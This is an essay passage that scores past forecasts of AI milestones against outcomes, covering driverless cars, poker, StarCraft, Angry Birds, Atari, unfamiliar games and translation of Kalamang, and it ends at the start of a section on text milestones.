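In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. They gave the models a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then scored their translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters matched a correct translation. The best model scored 45.8 when translating from English into Kalamang, and a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0. A few months later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, did about as well as that person.

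Unlike a grammar book, the survey's single document would not explain the language. This may matter less than it seems, because Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the book's benefit came from its translated examples rather than its explanations. A bigger difference is that the survey's system has to match a team of experts in deciphering languages, which is much harder than matching one person who has studied a book. The system also has to translate into English a language that nobody has described outside the document.

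## Driving: forecasts that were first too late and then too early

Expert opinion about driving swung from too pessimistic to too optimistic in about ten years. In 2004 two economists used driving as an example of what computers could not do. By 2016 car makers and technology companies were promising driverless cars by about 2020. A driverless taxi service opened to the public in 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. As of late 2026, nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

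### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do best at tasks for which someone can write down the rules. One of their examples of a task without such rules was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge the speed of the approaching cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what everyone will do next. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behaviour". Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, later put the line on a lecture slide with the news that Nevada had licensed a Google car in 2012. (The licence was for testing, with people on board.)

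Their view was reasonable in 2004. That March the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. The winning team's leader, Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, went on to start Google's self-driving project, which the company revealed in October 2010. By then its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles around California, according to Fortune's *Would you let Google drive you to work* (2010). VentureBeat reported that trained operators sat in the cars and occasionally took control, and that the cars had covered 1,000 miles without intervention.

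Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their error can't be measured in years. They were wrong about the method, because programs could learn much of the skill from examples without anyone discovering all the rules, as with "better shape" in Go. But they were right that the left turn is hard. In 2017 Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, still expected safe left turns to take five to ten years to perfect, because cars could not reliably guess what other drivers and pedestrians would do. Eponymous Pickle's blog post *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) quotes him from the Boston Globe.

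In 2010, Thrun put deployment more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). He was right. Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, ten years after the announcement.

### The promises for 2017 to 2021

Later industry forecasts were bolder, and many used the levels of automation defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the person can look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited area and set of conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

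| Forecaster and occasion | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, at the signing of a California law, September 2012 | You can "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | Phoenix volunteers rode with a safety driver from April 2017; public driverless rides began in October 2020 |
| Nissan, press release, August 2013 | "Multiple, commercially-viable" self-driving models | 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
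| Chris Urmson of Google, TED talk, March 2015 | His team was committed to his 11-year-old son not needing a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, interview, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | December 2017 | Missed |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, July 2016 | "Highly and fully automated driving" in series production | 2021 | BMW first sold a Level 3 system in 2024 |
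| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car with no steering wheel or pedals, in a taxi service | 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | An owner reported a coast-to-coast drive without intervention in late 2025, supervising throughout |
| General Motors, investor presentation, November 2017 | Driverless taxis "at scale" in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise offered public rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM shut the service down in 2024 |
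| Musk, Tesla investor event, April 2019 | "Over a million" robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla's first taxi service opened in 2025 with about 30 cars |
| Musk, video address, July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Missed |

Brin's forecast was worded loosely enough to be literally true, since ordinary people did experience the cars within five years, though with an employee behind the wheel. If he meant rides without a driver, the wait was eight years instead of at most five, so he was off by a factor of about 1.6. GM expected to wait about two years, and Cruise's small San Francisco service took just over four, a factor of two. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by a factor of four. Musk's forecast of December 2015 is already off by more than that, since he expected to wait two years and almost eleven have passed.

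The optimism was widespread, although these forecasters had something to sell and people tend to collect the embarrassing forecasts. More than 30 companies said they were working on the technology in 2017, according to Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017), and the most optimistic of them expected fully autonomous cars in regular use within three to five years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) keeps a list of 20 forecasts by executives, compiled in 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025 and, by his count, none had come true. His count is strict because he does not consider a car driverless if people can help it remotely.

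### The dissenters

Some specialists disagreed at the time. Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated vehicles at Berkeley for decades, wrote in Scientific American in 2016 that a car able to drive itself anywhere would not arrive until about 2075. Pratt said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5. Even Urmson had become more careful by March 2016, when he told an audience in Austin that press estimates ranged from three years to thirty and that both were partly right, because the cars would come to easy places first and hard ones much later. His forecast describes what has happened since better than any single date in the table.

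Brooks made the most detailed sceptical forecasts. He had already argued in a blog post that unusual situations would delay Level 4 and Level 5 cars for "a very long time". On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, most in the form "no earlier than", and promised to score them every year until 2050. His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), appeared in mid-2026.

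| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020; Brooks does not count services with remote help |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo served five cities in 2025, with dedicated taxis, and planned ten for 2026 |
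| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks has marked this correct 18 months early |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | Brooks knows of no city that has considered it, except perhaps Singapore |

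Brooks predicted much more accurately than the executives how slowly the services would spread. To disprove his 50-city prediction, Waymo would have to reach ten cities in 2026 and 50 in 2027.

Brooks's record looks better than it should, however, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given, and stays correct if the event never happens. Only one prediction in the table, about banning human drivers, also has a "by" date, and Brooks says that date is in grave danger because he was too optimistic.

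The 2032 prediction also looks doubtful. Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted, but he refused to count it because people can intervene remotely. In 2026 he relaxed his definition of driverless to include such services when he judged the 50-city prediction, a fair concession because it made that prediction harder for him to win. If the same definition applies to the 2032 prediction, that prediction was wrong. He expected a wait of at least 14 years and it took no more than seven, so he was too pessimistic by about the same factor by which GM was too optimistic.

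### What the 2016 survey said about truck drivers

The 2016 survey asked when machines could do the job of a truck driver better and more cheaply than people, counting feasibility rather than use. AI Impacts gives the raw medians:

| Question form | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | 10% chance in 5 years | 50% chance in 10 years | 90% chance in 20 years |
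| Fixed-years | 50% chance within 10 years | 75% chance within 20 years | 95% chance within 50 years |

Unusually for this survey, the two groups gave the same date for a 50% chance, the middle of 2026, and disagreed only about later years. The aggregate forecast, given in the paper's abstract, is 2027.

Respondents from different regions also gave similar answers. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had taken their first degree, and the 50% date was 10.2 years away for Asia, 10.6 for North America and 13.2 for Europe. But the Asian and North American groups were about ten years apart on the job of retail salesperson, and 44 years apart on machines outperforming people at every task. Driverless vehicles were in the news everywhere in 2016, which may have brought the driving estimates closer together.

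No company has publicly shown a system that does a truck driver's whole job, which includes reversing into crowded loading bays, checking the load, dealing with breakdowns and driving in snow. The raw median date passed a few months ago, and reaching the milestone by the aggregate date of 2027 would take remarkable progress.

A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the survey can't score badly on this question yet. The 20-year forecasts could score worse. If trucks still need drivers in 2036, the squared error will be 0.81 for the 90% forecast and 0.56 for the 75% forecast.

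In July and August 2016, just after the survey closed, BMW and Ford promised to have driverless cars in production by 2021. The machine learning researchers surveyed had given driverless trucks an even chance of being feasible five years after that. The forecasts cover different events, and driving trucks on motorways may be easier or harder than driving taxis in cities. But the researchers' dates were clearly more cautious, and they have held up better.

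### Industry surveys and the slipping date

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry three times, so we can see how quickly their forecasts change. McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports answers from 75 executives in 2021. They expected private cars to drive themselves on motorways at Level 4 by 2024 or 2025. They expected commercial driverless trucks and large-scale commercial robotaxi services in 2026 or later. No such private car had arrived by the end of 2025.

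By the summer of 2023, the forecast dates were two to three years later on average, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, a slip of 1.0 to 1.5 years per calendar year. At a rate of 1.0, the technology's expected arrival stays the same number of years away. Above 1.0 it gets further away, and below 1.0 it gets closer, though more slowly than people had expected.

McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports the third survey, taken about two years later, in which forecasts had slipped by one to two years on average. The rate had therefore fallen to between 0.5 and 1.0 years of slip per year elapsed. The table uses 2025 as the third survey's date.

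| Event | Date given in 2023 | Date given in 2025 | Slip per calendar year | Expected wait, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 0.5 | 6 years, then 5 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | 2030 | 2032 | 1.0 | 7 years, then 7 |
| Fully autonomous trucking | 2031 | 2032 | 0.5 | 8 years, then 7 |

These rates are rough. The article on the 2023 survey gives "by 2030" for robotaxis rather than 2029, which would mean the date did not slip. "Large scale" is not defined, and the respondents may have changed between surveys. But the difference between robotaxis and private cars makes sense, since robotaxis now carry paying passengers and Level 4 private cars do not exist. The executives who answered in 2025 also expected less of private cars than those in 2023. The largest group, 49%, thought the mass market in 2035 would still centre on advanced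 driver assistance, with the driver responsible. Only 39% expected a market centred on Level 3 or higher, down from 52% in 2023.

FleetOwner's *As ZEV adoption cools, truck OEMs look to autonomous and GenAI* reports that respondents to the third survey expect early driverless truck runs between motorway depots in 2029 and whole driverless journeys from sender to customer in 2032.

### Why good driving did not become a service

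In 2010, Google's cars could handle long stretches of ordinary road, which probably misled people about how much work remained. Most driving is easy, and a car that handles the easy part perfectly is still far from safe.

American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. A self-driving car that needs a human to intervene only once every 1,000 miles is impressive, but if even one in a hundred of those interventions prevented a crash, the car would crash about five times as often as a person without them. The situations that matter most are also too rare to turn up reliably in a test. Something that happens once in a million miles has only a 13% chance of appearing in 140,000 miles of driving. Engineers call these situations edge cases, and there are many kinds.

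Brooks describes an incident outside his house, on a steep street in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past its side, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze through the gap. He walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried twice more before turning round, probably after a person had intervened remotely. He thinks any human driver would have understood at once that the truck was not going to move and found another way.

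**Proof of safety** is a separate problem, because a company has to show that its cars are safe as well as make them so. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much driving this takes in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate r and deaths happen independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is

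e^(−rn)

A company can be 95% confident that its fleet is no worse than human drivers if a fleet with the human death rate would have at most a 5% chance of driving as far without a death. The distance required is n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.0/r, where r is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This comes to about 275 million miles without a single death, which would take a hundred test cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

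One death during the test, even if another driver caused it, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes far longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 43.6. The number of deaths varies by chance, typically by about its square root, which is 6.6 for the fleet. The gap of 10.9 deaths is 1.65 times this, just enough for 95% confidence. The hundred cars would need more than 200 years to drive 5 billion miles.

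No company could complete such a test before opening a service, so Waymo expanded in small steps and compared its cars with human drivers on types of crashes that are much more common than fatal ones. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million miles without a driver with estimates for people driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse (95% interval 39% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, the setting of Levy and Murnane's left-turn example.

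This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries on the streets where they operate. The researchers work for Waymo, though, and such comparisons depend on estimates of how many human crashes are never reported to the police. The cars drove these miles before Waymo offered the public rides on freeways. The miles are also too few to show much about deaths, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive 56.7 million miles without a death more than half the time.

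Larger fleets are reducing the time it takes to accumulate miles. McKinsey counts more than 450,000 robotaxi rides a week in the United States. If we assume that a ride averages five miles, robotaxis drive about 2.25 million miles a week with passengers. At that rate, 275 million miles would take a little over two years, and five billion would take about 43.

Mapping also slows expansion. Waymo's cars compare their sensor readings with a detailed map made in advance, so the company has to survey each new city and test its cars there. The consultancy BCG estimates in *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* that entering an urban market takes up to two years and $15–30 million. At that rate, going from 10 cities to 50 would cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion. Waymo can afford this because Google's parent backs it, but it also needs time to get cars, depots and local permits.

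Waymo's driverless cars still rely on people. Its remote assistants do not steer, but they can tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or take a different route. According to Brooks, Waymo also has agents who talk to passengers, and it pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that someone left open. He reports a common belief that cars in such services need human help every few miles, but the companies do not publish the figure. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for some 3,000 cars. If so, there is one assistant for every 43 cars, a small part of the labour a taxi company needs.

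The arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm first. The requests piled up, stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo had to suspend the service.

Cost and regulation matter too. In the first two McKinsey surveys, about 60% of respondents called regulation the main bottleneck. In the third, cost was the biggest difficulty, and cost estimates for autonomous trucking had risen by 50 to 60% since 2023. Companies also depend on regulators' trust, which they can lose quickly. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open with the authorities about it. GM suspended the service within weeks.

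### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. At the end of 2025 it served parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 cars in the five cities, including 800 in San Francisco. Waymo promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and in the middle of the year Brooks, who is not an enthusiast, expected it to succeed.

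Waymo has had setbacks. It pulled back from freeway driving on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in northern San Francisco as people drove to see the fireworks. Its nearest American rival, Amazon's Zoox, uses purpose-built cars with no steering wheel but operates only in small areas of San Francisco and Las Vegas.

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he lowered the forecast to about 60, double the fleet at the time. Brooks says that as of mid-2026 every Tesla taxi still has a human driver inside or a car following right behind. A taxi with only a chase car counts as driverless here, since nobody inside can take over, but Tesla is still testing this arrangement, not running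 it as a business.

In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in parts of several large cities. Baidu began charging for rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. McKinsey puts the Chinese total at more than 250,000 rides a week, a little over half the American figure. Europe has had more than 35 pilot projects but nothing on that scale.

Trucks are at an earlier stage. In spring 2025 Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it said the software still did all the driving. Kodiak runs driverless trucks on private roads in a Texas oilfield. About two-thirds of US states are favourable to autonomous trucks, according to FleetOwner, so the law is not the main obstacle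 in much of the country.

Forecasts of limited driverless services have come true, mostly a few years late. Anyone with the right app can take a driverless taxi in parts of several American and Chinese cities, and a few driverless trucks run on set routes. A 2012 forecast that driverless taxis would be available by 2020 would have been right for Phoenix but too early for almost everywhere else.

No company has fulfilled the larger promise of a car that can drive itself anywhere. In January 2026, Brooks noted that none claimed Level 5, and Waymo had set no date for opening in cities that regularly get heavy snow. A private car that takes its sleeping owner home, as Nissan and Tesla seemed to promise, is even further off. A robotaxi company can choose its streets, suspend service in a storm and send someone to close a door, but a manufacturer that sells cars to the public has to make them work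 wherever their owners take them. McKinsey's respondents do not expect even Level 4 city driving in private cars before 2032.

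## Poker, StarCraft, Atari and Angry Birds

Researchers can improve game-playing programs quickly if they want to, because a program can lose a million times without hurting anyone, whereas a company has to prove a driverless car safe before putting it on public roads. For the 2016 survey's six game milestones besides Go, the number of well-funded researchers who wanted to work on a game seems to have mattered about as much as how hard the game was.

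The table gives the aggregate forecasts of Grace and colleagues and the raw medians that Levermore lists for the fixed-probability form. The last column is based only on public results.

| Milestone | Respondents | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Aggregate forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 37 | 1, 3, 5.5 | 3.6 years (start of 2020) | Met in July 2019 |
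| StarCraft 2 | 24 | 2, 5, 10 | 6 years (mid-2022) | Not met |
| Angry Birds | 39 | 2, 4, 6 | 3 years (mid-2019) | Not met |
| All Atari games | 38 | 5, 10, 15 | 8.8 years (spring 2025) | Probably met in March 2020 |
| Half of Atari games in 20 minutes | 33 | 2, 5, 10 | 6.6 years (start of 2023) | Not shown |
| Random unfamiliar game | 44 | 5, 10, 15 | 12.4 years (late 2028) | Not met |

### Poker

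Respondents estimated when AI would "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Its main event is a no-limit Texas hold'em tournament, in which each player has two hidden cards and can bet any number of chips they hold. More than 8,500 people entered in 2019, so even someone ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would have had only about a 0.1% chance. The milestone therefore probably means playing as well as the people who win, rather than being likely to win.

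Hidden cards defeat the methods that worked for chess and Go, because the best move depends on what the opponent believes. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100, with either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent can pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If a fraction b of these bets are bluffs, paying gains the opponent, on average,

200b − 100(1 − b)

which is zero when b is one third. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time and lose little. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent profits by always paying. A good program therefore has to find the right mixture of moves.

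The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, works out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If raising has a total of 30, calling has 10 and folding has a negative total, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. In two-player games, the program's average strategy over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

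In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 two-player hands. It won about 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the forced bets that open a hand). Two years earlier, a program from the same university had lost to professionals by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, winning about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. Alexander reports that all three judges of the survey's milestones accepted this as meeting the poker milestone.

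Pluribus appeared 3.1 years after the survey, almost exactly at the raw median and about half a year before the aggregate date. Respondents to the 2022 survey still dated the milestone to 2027. Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, whereas a tournament player's chips rise and fall, but a lab could probably have adapted it within a year. The method worked with six players, although the theory gives no guarantee for that many. Computing the main strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost less than $150 at cloud prices.

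### StarCraft from a video of the screen

In StarCraft 2, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own forces. A player can have 200 units, each with hundreds of possible actions, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The milestone was for an AI to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", working from "a video of the screen".

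DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first from recorded human games and then by playing against many versions of itself. It beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in test matches on 19 December 2018. DeepMind (2019) announced the result the next month. That version could see everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move the view. MaNa won a live game in January against a version that also had to move its view.

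A later version played on the public European server under that restriction and a limit on how fast it could act. It earned a Grandmaster rating, which put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. That is roughly the top 135. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said that 50 to 100 people could probably still beat it, according to Fortune (2019).

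A Grandmaster rating falls short of the survey's wording, since a program has to be as good as the best players to beat them half the time. AlphaStar also got a list of the visible units, with their positions and health, directly from the game's software, so it didn't have to recognise them in an image of a crowded screen.

AlphaStar came this close less than three and a half years after the survey, well before either 50% date. DeepMind then moved on to other problems, and no program appears to have met the question's full wording since. The respondents' forecast counts as a miss on the public record, but they may have been right that a lab could do it by 2022.

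### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player uses a slingshot to fire birds at structures that shelter pigs. The milestone was to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players", and its aggregate forecast was the soonest of all 32. (By raw median, poker was expected a year sooner.)

This goal in the survey came from a contest that researchers have run since 2012. Programs in the contest receive screenshots and have no access to the game's internal physics, according to *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*. The organiser, Jochen Renz, told The Leader at the first contest that "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen". A chess program can calculate exactly what the board will look like after a move, but an Angry Birds program has to predict from a picture how a tower will fall, and a slight change in the angle of a shot can alter the result.

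The organisers were still optimistic. IJCAI (2013), the conference that hosted that year's event, told human entrants that this "might be the last chance to beat AI". People and the two best programs would play the same levels with the same time limit, and could replay levels. The highest total score would win.

TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017) reported that humans were still unbeaten at Angry Birds that year. In the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* (2018), the student team whose program finished second among the programs that year called beating the best human "even tougher" than the final it had just lost. In December 2022, the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quoted the contest's website as saying that no program came close to good human players. No program based on deep learning, the approach behind AlphaGo and AlphaStar,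 had reached the semi-finals. No report of a machine victory since then has turned up.

Respondents had given this milestone a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2022. Alexander, writing the next year, found no other milestone that had missed its 90% date. If the milestone is counted as missed, the forecast has a squared error of 0.81.

But very few well-funded teams had tried to build a program that plays Angry Birds. The first prize in 2013 was $1,500, and the winning program came from three people at the Swiss university EPFL who worked on it partly in their spare time, according to EPFL's *Angry Birds*. No leading AI lab appears to have entered the contest. For StarCraft, by contrast, DeepMind had a large team and a great deal of computing power.

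The survey asked what such a lab could build within a year if it chose to, and a decade of small teams losing tells us little about that. Some invented numbers show how little. Start with the respondents' 90% belief that the task is feasible. If no big lab is trying, there might be only a 10% chance that someone would publicly succeed even at a feasible task. The lack of a success should then lower the 90% only to

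(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 89%

If several big labs had been trying, with a 90% chance of success at a feasible task, their failure would lower the forecast to 47%. The same public record can therefore barely change the forecast or lower it sharply, depending on who was trying.

This shouldn't entirely excuse the respondents. Academic teams tried several methods over ten years, and their slow progress suggests that the task was harder than a three-year forecast implied. I suspect a lab could have won by 2022 if it had built a fast copy of the game and trained on millions of shots, but nobody has tested this.

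### Atari games, with and without a time limit

Atari's 1970s and 1980s console games became a standard test after DeepMind published a program in 2015 that learned to play them from the screen image and the score. The survey asked when AI would "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge".

DeepMind's Agent57 did this in March 2020 on the 57 Atari games that researchers normally use. Its predecessors had failed at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points. Agent57 received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also learned many styles of play at once, which differed in how much they favored exploration and how much weight they gave to later rewards. It chose which style to try next using a rule much like the one in Monte Carlo tree search.

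The aggregate date was spring 2025, so on this reading the experts were five years too cautious. But Levermore and Alexander both count the milestone as unmet in early 2023. "All" could mean every one of the hundreds of games for Atari's console. The narrower reading seems better to me, because the survey's other Atari question gives the share on which the 2015 program beat testers as "47% of games", which is 23 of the 49 games in DeepMind's test at the time.

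The disagreement affects the survey's overall Brier score, which is the average squared error across 32 milestones. Levermore treats this forecast as a 10% probability, so changing his verdict would raise its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81 and the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.235.

Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of play to pass the human score on every game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 42 years for a single game. The survey's other Atari milestone allowed a program only 20 minutes of practice before it had to beat novices at half of the games.

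EfficientZero, published by Weirui Ye and colleagues in 2021, came closest at the time. It learned to predict what would happen after each action and searched those predictions for good moves. Training also compared each predicted next state with the actual one, so the program could learn from every step, even when the score did not change. KataGo's map of final ownership served a similar purpose in Go. After about two hours of play, EfficientZero's median score across 26 games was higher than a human tester's.

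Two hours is about six times the survey's limit, but a practised tester is also harder to beat than a novice. Later programs, including a second version of EfficientZero in 2024, did better with the same two hours. Researchers had adopted two hours as their standard limit, so they had little reason to publish results at 20 minutes. Levermore judged the milestone unmet, and nobody has shown that it was met, but I would not count this as a clear failure of the forecast.

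### An unfamiliar game within ten minutes

The hardest of these milestones required a program to play a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a difficult one, as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of game time. The program could train on other games first.

Programs have long been able to play new games if someone gives them the rules in a formal language. Barney Pell's Metagamer did this for chess-like games in the early 1990s, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). People usually have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar video game by playing it, using what they already know about doors, ladders and falling objects.

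Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *AI GameStore*. They built simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, a shop for computer games, and gave 106 people and seven general AI models two minutes on each game they played. The models could not react in real time, so the software paused the game every second while they chose their next actions. Even with these pauses, the best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

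That figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, and Ying and colleagues counted anything below 1% of the human median as 1%. A model that scored 25% on two thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would get about 8.5%. The actual results were close to this. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually scored 10–30% on the others. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

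Julian Togelius and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, which Popular Science reported in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. They expected "almost certain failure" from a language model playing a game it had not seen, and thought nobody was seriously attempting the general problem.

Both groups wrote before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation originally used the second-best human on each level as its standard, but found that one unlucky early choice could spoil a player's score.

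Astra has two scores, from two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write for itself | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

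Memory seems to explain most of the gap. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Many reports compare Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% instead, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

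The adapter score is arguably more relevant to the survey's question, because feasibility depends on the whole system and a lab trying to reach the milestone could give its system any memory it liked. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

ARC-AGI-3's games are still very different from a randomly selected computer game. Its designers made them for the test and kept them small, and nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. Astra succeeded by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, a method that suits puzzles with exact rules better than three-dimensional adventures or racing games. ARC-AGI-3 is harder than the survey's milestone in one respect, because it gives players no instructions, while most commercial games teach beginners how to play.

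Ying and colleagues' results may already be out of date, because the models they tested were weak at memory and at learning how a game works, which are both central to ARC-AGI-3. Astra's score on their 100 games would be much better evidence, but none appears to have been published. Their test also left out games that need more than a few minutes or a lot of specialised knowledge, whereas the survey explicitly included difficult games. The raw median forecast for this milestone was mid-2026, which has passed, and the aggregate forecast is late 2028.

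## Essays, answers, songs and novels

Ten milestones in the 2016 survey involved producing text, code, speech or music. Machines met most of the text and speech milestones between 2021 and 2025, several years before the aggregate predicted date in some cases. Songs and novels are harder to judge because a place on a chart depends on buyers and marketing as well as the work.

The table's aggregate forecasts come from Grace and colleagues, and its raw medians come from AI Impacts. The "within 10 years" column gives answers from people who saw the fixed-years form.

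| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Aggregate forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python algorithms | 3, 10, 20 | 50% | 8.2 years (late summer 2024) | Met in 2021 |
| Factual questions | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | 7.2 years (late summer 2023) | Met between 2022 and 2025 or later, depending on the test |
| Open-ended questions | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | 9.8 years (spring 2026) | Probably met by late 2022 |
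| Questions without definite answers | 4, 10, 17.5 | 40% | 10 years (mid-2026) | Met in November 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 25% | 9.6 years (start of 2026) | Met between November 2022 and March 2023 |
| Transcribing noisy speech | 5, 10, 20 | 65% | 7.8 years (spring 2024) | Probably met in September 2022 |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | 9 years (mid-2025) | Probably met, but not fully tested |
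| US Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | 27.5% | 11.4 years (late 2027) | Hot 100 hit in 2026, Top 40 place unconfirmed |
| Song indistinguishable from a named artist's | 5, 10, 20 | 60% | 10.8 years (spring 2027) | Untested |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 10, 30, 50 | 1% | 33 years (mid-2049) | Apparently not met |

### Code and questions

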